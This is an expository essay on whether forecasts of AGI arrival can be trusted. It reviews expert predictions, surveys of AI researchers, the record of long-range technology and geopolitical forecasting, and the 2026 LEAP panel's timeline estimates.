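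Sand is right that the future not existing yet doesn't in itself stop us from knowing about it. Astronomers know that there will be a total solar eclipse on August 2, 2027. But predicting an event is usually harder than working out that one has happened. A volcanic eruption leaves ash in many places, and a geologist can tell that it happened from a few of the deposits. To predict the eruption, the geologist would have to know nearly all the relevant conditions underground, because one overlooked factor could prevent it. The philosopher Carol Cleland uses this asymmetry to explain how historical scientists can do well without controlled experiments. If AGI is coming, its causes may already exist, but it can't have left any traces.

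*What can we know about the future?* (Clardy, 2021) argues that knowledge must be true as well as believed and justified, and that the results of futures studies "are not and cannot be knowledge". Clardy calls them "representations of the future" and sorts them into predictions, projections and forecasts, scenarios, visions, and structures for action. The argument about knowledge seems too strict, since it would apparently mean that astronomers don't know about the 2027 eclipse. The classification is more useful, because people often mistake one kind of representation for another. When a company describes its vision of AGI by 2030, it is partly describing what it wants, but newspapers may report the vision as a prediction.

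Kuusi and colleagues settle for well-argued belief, but they don't count a study as research if it collects the trends that point to one outcome and ignores those that point elsewhere. Plenty of writing about AGI, by both enthusiasts and sceptics, would fail this test. Kuusi and colleagues also suggest calling an outcome possible only if a chain of causes connects it to present evidence.

In *The shining*, Virmajoki leaves open whether futurology is a science. He recommends looking at what its researchers do, what they want to achieve and whether their methods suit those goals. This seems the best approach. A workshop that helps a ministry prepare for several outcomes can succeed without predicting anything, but someone who announces a date for AGI needs some reason to think that their method produces accurate dates.

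### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

In January 2022, the newspaper La Presse reported predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind current AI, replied in *Superintelligence* that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can be stuck on a problem for a long time, as it has been on unifying the forces of physics, or it can move quickly after a breakthrough. He thought people should be more wary of such predictions the more exact they seemed.

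He was still confident about several things that didn't involve dates. He gave the usual argument that the brain shows AGI is possible, and added that people could build something smarter than themselves because AI can have more memory, more data and fewer biases. He thought it far from certain that anyone could build AI *wildly* smarter than people, since many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Because nobody knew how fast AI would advance, he wanted governments to start regulating it right away.

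These views are consistent, but Bengio didn't mention that he had a rough timeline of his own. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, written in 2023, he recalls having thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so he assumed that losing control of AI would be a danger only in the distant future. He carried on with his research. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised him, he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. That range runs from roughly 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to score the forecast.

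In the meantime, he hadn't found a scientific basis for dates. In the same essay, he writes that mathematical models of research, technology and politics can't settle the debate, and that AI researchers have to reason more like social scientists. He thinks scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but decision-makers have to act under uncertainty.

His later statements have also been ranges. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) reports his view that superhuman AI could arrive in the next two decades "or even the next few years". It also notes that in 2012 he called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years". ChatGPT came out ten years later. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought AI could perform most human tasks within five years, or could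 progress more slowly if the technology reaches unseen limits.

Anyone who makes long-term plans relies on some estimate of when AGI will come. People who refuse to state one can easily act as though it were far away, as Bengio says he did. A stated range of 5 to 20 years can be checked against what happens, even though it may have no scientific basis.

### Views of history

Many other experts were not persuaded by the systems that changed Bengio's mind. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this is because the dispute is mainly about history and philosophy rather than technical facts. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence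 can exist without biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

The disagreement about the path is clearest in the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he thinks new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. A sceptic could accept every measurement of computer chips that Kurzweil uses and still doubt that the next technology will arrive on time, and more measurements of existing chips wouldn't settle the disagreement.

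The historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast in the 1900s. He based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Some people would now say he was only slightly too early. This rather supports Fisher and Severini, since people's views of history seem to affect even whether they think the forecast failed.

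Their thesis is about whether AGI will transform society, and it explains disagreements about dates less convincingly. Bengio changed his estimate between 2022 and 2023 because AI systems did things he hadn't expected, and he doesn't report any new view of history in that time. Disagreements about the next few years also depend on measurable things, such as how much compute companies can buy. Views of history probably matter more when a forecast covers many decades or is about society rather than machines.

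### Probabilities without a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could justify such an estimate by induction from past cases, as car insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past cases are comparable to extinction by AI. A forecaster could also deduce it from a model. Scientists can do this for asteroids, using physics and data from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI research and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

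Their best evidence is how widely the answers vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

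Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their forecasts of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, about events of every likelihood, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better.

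That number depends heavily on the set-up. Suppose instead that both forecasters answer the same 800 questions, all about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The second forecaster gives every event 1% and so expects 8 of them to happen, but on average only 4 will. As a result, the first forecaster gets the better score about 95% of the time. Scoring can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, as long as there are many small risks to ask about. The objection about similarity is harder to answer, because skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction by AI.

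Forecasters reply that avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast, and it is harder to score than a numerical one because people interpret words like "probably" very differently.

Forecasters also think numbers are useful for events without close precedents, because the numbers show how opinion shifts as evidence comes in. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They gave 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on February 24. The Brier scores for the three forecasts are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09.

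This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it gives little reason to trust any particular probability of extinction. One success is weak evidence, and there are many precedents for an invasion by an army already gathered at a border. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a point about legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a bare number doesn't provide one. Forecasters can partly meet this demand by publishing their reasoning, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

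Forecasts of AGI meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard better than forecasts of extinction do. They approve of forecasting AI milestones, because milestones are common enough for forecasters to build up a record, but they object to how the milestones are defined. In 2024 Metaculus showed a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters who want a record have to choose milestones narrow enough to score, and then need a separate argument that reaching those milestones brings AGI closer.

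## How long-range forecasts on other subjects have turned out

Very few forecasts of AGI have come due, but forecasts about weapons, populations and medicine go back far enough that people can check how they turned out. Luke Muehlhauser tried to do this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose decisions often depend on events decades away. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much from forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because hardly anyone set them up so that they could be checked fairly.

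### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters wrote that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". This came true in 1997 if beating the world chess champion counts as high-IQ, but not if the machine must also hold a sensible conversation. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion by 2000 is much easier to score because it can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, though one must still decide whether an error of 4% counts as a miss.

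Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true number, but they gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Forecasters can also do well simply by choosing easy questions. To find out whether they chose easy ones, a researcher would need to know how accurate ordinary educated people's guesses, or a straight line through the past data, would have been on the same questions, and almost nobody recorded that at the time.

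Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the best-known exercises nor their funders ever checked whether the forecasts were right.

He commissioned a new study anyway. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology took 769 forecasts from 16 reports and established the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the actual date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

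About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. The rule allows a window of 18 years for a thirty-year forecast but only six for a ten-year forecast, so similar success rates mean that forecasters were much less precise about more distant events.

Mullins also found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts based on expert opinion only 16%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. These figures don't show that AGI forecasters should extend trends and ignore experts. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single report, which Helmer co-wrote at RAND in 1964 using the Delphi method. The trend forecasts came from three reports, and their success rates ranged widely, from 20% for a United Nations agency's report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space,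 so the subject may have mattered as much as the method. Muehlhauser also isn't convinced by the figure for random guessing.

### The Year 2000

The most famous old forecasts are in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each forecast. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 a plain mistake and 5 a baffling mistake.

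*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and that about 45 of the 100 passed. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven judges gave it 2 and the eighth gave it 3. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book by the 30% rule and counted 12 successes.

The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

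Kahn and Wiener were probably very overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser considers other readings, since the two men also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as roughly even bets, so they must have been considerably more confident about the first 100.

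About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The economist John Kay similarly observes that the book predicted far more change in materials, transport and medicine than occurred, and that electronics was the only large area where someone projecting from the 1960s would have expected too little change.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, some of them taken from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts 76% accurate on average. The average was 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour.

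This is encouraging for AGI forecasters, because AGI would also be a kind of computing. Albright suggests that the steady improvement of computers, already visible in 1967, made that field easier to predict. However, the successes on Kahn and Wiener's list were mostly wider uses of technologies that already existed in 1967, such as computers, lasers and communications satellites. Predicting that a working technology will become cheap and common is easier than predicting when someone will invent a new one.

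The 76% also depends on lenient scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if anyone in the world had shown a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally by 2020, and they removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring. They cite an earlier study in which only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, but that study used the 30% rule, which also counts an event that arrives too early as a failure. Much of the gap between 14% and 76% must come from the different scoring rules. The gap is wider for Ray Kurzweil's predictions. He claims that 86% were right, but the programmer Dan Luu checked a list that an admirer had cited in support of that claim and put the figure at 7%.

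Kott and Perconti also admit that they didn't count the important technologies the forecasters missed. A forecaster who made one safe prediction and foresaw nothing else could therefore score 100%.

It isn't clear that experts predict technology better than other people. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did barely better than other people, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

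### A test over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, ran the best-designed test of long-range forecasting so far. In 1988 and 1997, alongside a larger project on short-range forecasts, he asked specialists and well-educated generalists for probabilities of events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

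Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997 there were only 34, of whom 11 were specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes and secession. In both years they estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Participants spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%.

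India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years, five of the 42 25-year nuclear questions (12%) had positive outcomes. Nine of the 40 borders (23%) changed. The table gives the average Brier scores (lower is better). For comparison, it includes an imaginary forecaster who knew exactly what share of the events would happen, but not which ones, and always gave that share as the probability.

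| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Imaginary forecaster | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

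The specialists in nuclear weapons forecast proliferation more accurately than the generalists at every time horizon. They put the average chance of nuclear proliferation over 25 years at 71% to 75% for each of India, Pakistan and North Korea, while the generalists put it at 51% to 54%. They were also better at ruling countries out, giving Taiwan a 1% chance where the generalists gave it 7%. Their worst miss was Iran, which had not declared a weapon by 2022 although they had given it a 52% chance. Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting border changes.

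Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and the average error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues also measure the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts on nuclear weapons, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

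The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, thinks expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. A country that wants a bomb needs particular materials and skills, and a government willing to face sanctions or an attack, whereas the reasons borders change differ from one dispute to the next. Poast adds, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, that people who only follow the news tend to overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Both explanations are plausible, but explanations are easier to find once the results are known.

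I would not put much weight on the exact size of the specialists' lead, since it depends heavily on three countries.

Tetlock and colleagues tested how fragile the lead is by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired the bomb, the lead would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, it would have been smaller but not gone.

### Why slow change makes an easy test

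Nuclear status and borders rarely change, so a forecaster can score well without knowing anything about them. Someone who gave every country a 0% chance of declaring a nuclear weapon within 25 years would have been right 88% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.12. If a share *b* of the events happen, always answering 0% gives a score of *b*, and always answering *b* gives *b*(1 − *b*). Both are small when *b* is small, so a score of 0.05 is less impressive than it sounds.

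A fairer measure of skill is how much lower the real forecasters' error was than the imaginary forecaster's. By the rounded scores in the table, the nuclear specialists' error was lower by about half at 25 years, and the generalists' by about a fifth. On borders, both groups' error was lower by roughly a third at ten years but by only about an eighth at 25, so they had lost most of their skill by then.

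Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects because many sceptics thought nobody could forecast world politics 25 years ahead, and one clear exception would be enough to refute them. They didn't expect participants to name the American president 25 years later. They concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", but they also report that the specialists kept their lead when only the hard cases counted. That lead therefore didn't come only from ruling out easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil.

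The same caution applies to forecasting records on AGI. Someone who has said "not in the next five years" every year since the 1950s has an excellent record by most definitions of AGI, but could have achieved it without knowing anything about computers.

### What carries over to AGI

The 25-year results suggest that a long time horizon does not by itself make forecasting hopeless. Specialists may be able to say something useful about AGI decades ahead if it has a few necessary conditions that they understand and can track, as nuclear weapons do. Their expertise may not help much if AGI can come about in many unrelated ways, as border changes do.

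Two practical lessons also seem likely to carry over. Averaging many people's forecasts gave better scores than most of those people got alone, and it helped most at 25 years. Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period got longer. If an event that hasn't happened yet always has a 20% chance of happening in the next five years, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2031 and 40% by the end of 2051 is assuming that its arrival becomes less likely after the first five years. The forecaster may have good reasons for that, such as a limit on how long companies can keep increasing their spending, but should be able to name them.

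The base rate does not carry over to AGI. In 1988 the participants knew that nuclear weapons worked, that several countries had built them, and roughly what it had taken. They only had to judge who would be next. Forecasting AGI is more like predicting in 1930, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, when someone would build the first nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser sees the same difficulty in the work of his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, because some of its forecasts are about things that have never happened, whereas Tetlock's questions suited forecasts from base rates.

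Long records can make the stated uncertainty of even very distant forecasts reasonably accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* describes tests of statistical models that forecast economic growth and inflation up to 50 years ahead. Ranges meant to contain the true figure 68% of the time did so about that often in the median country, though the results varied considerably between countries. Economists can do this because they have many decades of annual figures from many countries. AGI forecasters have long records of things like computing power, but no record of past AGI arrivals.

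The closest parallel to AGI in Tetlock's data is a 1997 question about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. The specialists gave this a 5% chance within ten years and the generalists gave it 13%. Over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' knowledge no longer made a difference to the forecast. No such attack came, so the specialists got the better ten-year score. If one had come in those ten years, the generalists would have scored better, even though the specialists would have known just as much about nuclear weapons.

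## Expert opinion about when AI will match people

With no base rate for AGI, most people who want a date ask the experts. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau concluded that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task, and he listed the features of tasks that experts do well. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, applied his list to forecasts of human-level AI. This is how dating AGI compares on the most relevant features today:

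| Feature | Experts judge well when | Dating AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | They soon learn whether they were right | No result until AGI arrives |
| Repetition | They do the same task many times | AGI arrives for the first time only once |
| Stability | The thing they are judging stays the same | Methods and budgets change every year |
| Agreement | They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what AGI is |
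| Decomposition | They can split the problem into parts | Partly possible |
| Decision aids | They have tools such as formulas | Models exist, but none has a record of dating AGI |
| Errors | Everyone expects some mistakes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought only the last feature was clearly favourable. The lack of feedback is especially serious, because experts perform much worse when results come late or never.

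Individual experts can improve their forecasts somewhat by splitting the problem into parts or practising on related questions that resolve soon. They also often do better when they write down their criteria, turn them into a simple formula and use its result. For example, an expert could estimate how much compute AGI needs and how fast compute is growing, and then calculate the year. The answer still depends heavily on the expert's judgement of how much compute would be enough.

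### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala also examined past predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the dates to experts and 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs.

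The predicted dates varied widely. Even excluding dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Predictions fifty years apart were common, so many forecasters must be badly wrong, no matter when AI arrives.

Over a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years from the time of writing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too late for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their career.

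Another popular theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this theory. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The dataset has several weaknesses. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by himself, taking the midpoint of a range and deciding what someone meant by "within thirty years". Some forecasters were writing about superintelligence and others about something slightly below human level, but he did not adjust their dates for the difference. The data also cover only people who chose to publish a prediction.

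In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, reported that the study's comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public version of the dataset did not record who was an expert. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that experts know no more than amateurs about when AI will arrive, though people still cite it as evidence for that. The wide spread of predictions and the cluster at 16 to 25 years don't depend on who counted as an expert.

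The clustered predictions also look more plausible now than they did in 2012. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2026 to 2035, and many forecasters now find those dates plausible. But a person who says "about twenty years" in every decade will eventually be right without having learned anything. The pattern is a reason to doubt how people arrived at their dates, but it can't show that any particular date is wrong.

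### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

Armstrong and colleagues assessed how credible some famous predictions would have seemed when they were made, and found that it is hard to tell in advance which experts to believe.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the next summer studying "artificial intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

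Few people were better qualified to make this forecast. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They knew from experience what computers could do, and their proposal divided the problem into sensible parts, so they did fairly well by Shanteau's criteria. But the problems were far harder than they thought. Computers could already do calculations that only very clever people could do, and nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be more difficult. Rochester's computer had about nine kilobytes of memory, so the four men were also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that intelligence needs very little of what goes on in a brain.

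Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal "wildly inaccurate", which is a little harsh because it promised only an advance, not a finished machine. But it did badly underestimate the difficulty.

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, wrote a paper for RAND that compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He had noticed a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected more difficulties because human language is ambiguous and people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things. He was largely right about the next few decades, but wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near their limit and that nobody could use them to work directly towards building intelligent machines.

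Armstrong published this case as a blog post, *AI prediction case study 2*, and one reader objected that Dreyfus was a stopped clock, like someone who says "not in the next five years" every year. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given the right reasons. I think both have a point. The 1965 paper was worth reading for its reasons, because AI researchers could have checked what Dreyfus wrote about language. But those reasons didn't make him a reliable guide to later decades, when researchers found ways around the obstacles he had identified.

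These two cases are famous partly because their outcomes were so surprising, so they don't show that outsiders forecast better than experts. Armstrong and colleagues think outsiders' predictions are usually wrong.

Their test of Ray Kurzweil is more systematic. In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

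| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

A success rate of 42% is quite good for predictions ten years ahead, many of which were specific. But Kurzweil scored himself at 102 out of 108 (94%) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) on another, and a forecaster who marks most of his misses as hits can't improve from feedback. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his basic model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, deserves more trust than his personal judgement.

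### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach researchers who would never publish a date of their own. AI Impacts has run the best-known series. In the summer of 2022 it contacted people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. In October 2023 it covered six publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. It kept the main questions almost the same, so Grace and colleagues could compare the answers with those from an earlier survey in 2016. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

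| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the little more than a year before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The larger sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest. The wording doesn't explain it either, because even the question format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast of 2022.

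In these surveys, the forecast time until AI matches people fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, which doesn't fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away.

Still, forecasts for narrower tasks changed surprisingly little. Both surveys asked when AI would be able to do 32 such tasks, including folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the predicted dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. This makes the 13-year shift look more like a change in people's general impression of AI than the result of working through what it still couldn't do.

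Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who has seen a third of the distance covered in ten years should expect the rest to take another twenty, if the pace stays the same. The median answer implied 19 more years, reasonably close to the 24 from the direct question. But the 19-year figure assumes no acceleration, and 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

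Other answers are hard to reconcile. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be better than people at *every* task by 2047. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with an average, and part from asking about a job rather than tasks, but the gap is still very large. The respondents also underestimated near-term progress. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

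### Who answers

The results could be biased because 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that any bias is probably small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. A similarly large survey by other researchers had a 4% response rate.

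AI Impacts also found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Those who did respond expected machines to outperform people sooner, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

Most of this defence concerns the survey's results on human extinction, where critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The defence works about as well for the forecast dates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have dominated the results. But this also means that few of these AI researchers were experts on the future of AI, since over 90% hadn't thought extensively about the question.

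Averaging many rough guesses can give a good estimate if the errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out. AI researchers are unlikely to make independent errors, since they read the same papers and use the same products. The events of a single year moved their combined forecast by 13 years. Surveying more researchers gives a clearer picture of what they think, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

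The 2023 figures are also getting old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026. A newer survey of AI researchers appeared in November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that preference can't be converted into a date for when AI will match people.

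### The expert panel in 2026

The most recent forecast dates from a large group of experts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel that also made the Millennium Prize forecasts. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, but LEAP surveys the same people each time, so FRI can see whether individuals have changed their minds. FRI also defines experts more broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's second wave, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

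LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human. The Forecasting Research Institute will ask the panel whether such a system exists, and will count the answer as yes if more than half of the members agree.

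The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Experts then gave dates on the assumption that it would, and the median was 2050. It is easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. For someone who held all the median views, the overall chances would be:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
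|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the probability of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047 if it happens.

This is later than the AI researchers' date from 2023, even though AI has progressed rapidly in the two and a half years since and LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. The later date doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical, because the two groups contain different people and LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways. It requires the system to be on sale and to beat very good professionals.

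Panel members who answered both the first and eighth waves raised their expectations. Both times, FRI asked them to rank AI's impact by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how much AI improved in those nine months, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

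The experts' shorter-range forecasts make 2050 look rather late. They also forecast when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. So the typical expert expects about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms top professionals in every office job. That gap makes sense if most jobs are much harder to automate than programming, perhaps because their goals are vaguer and nobody can check the results automatically, but less so if AI that can program for a day would greatly speed up AI research.

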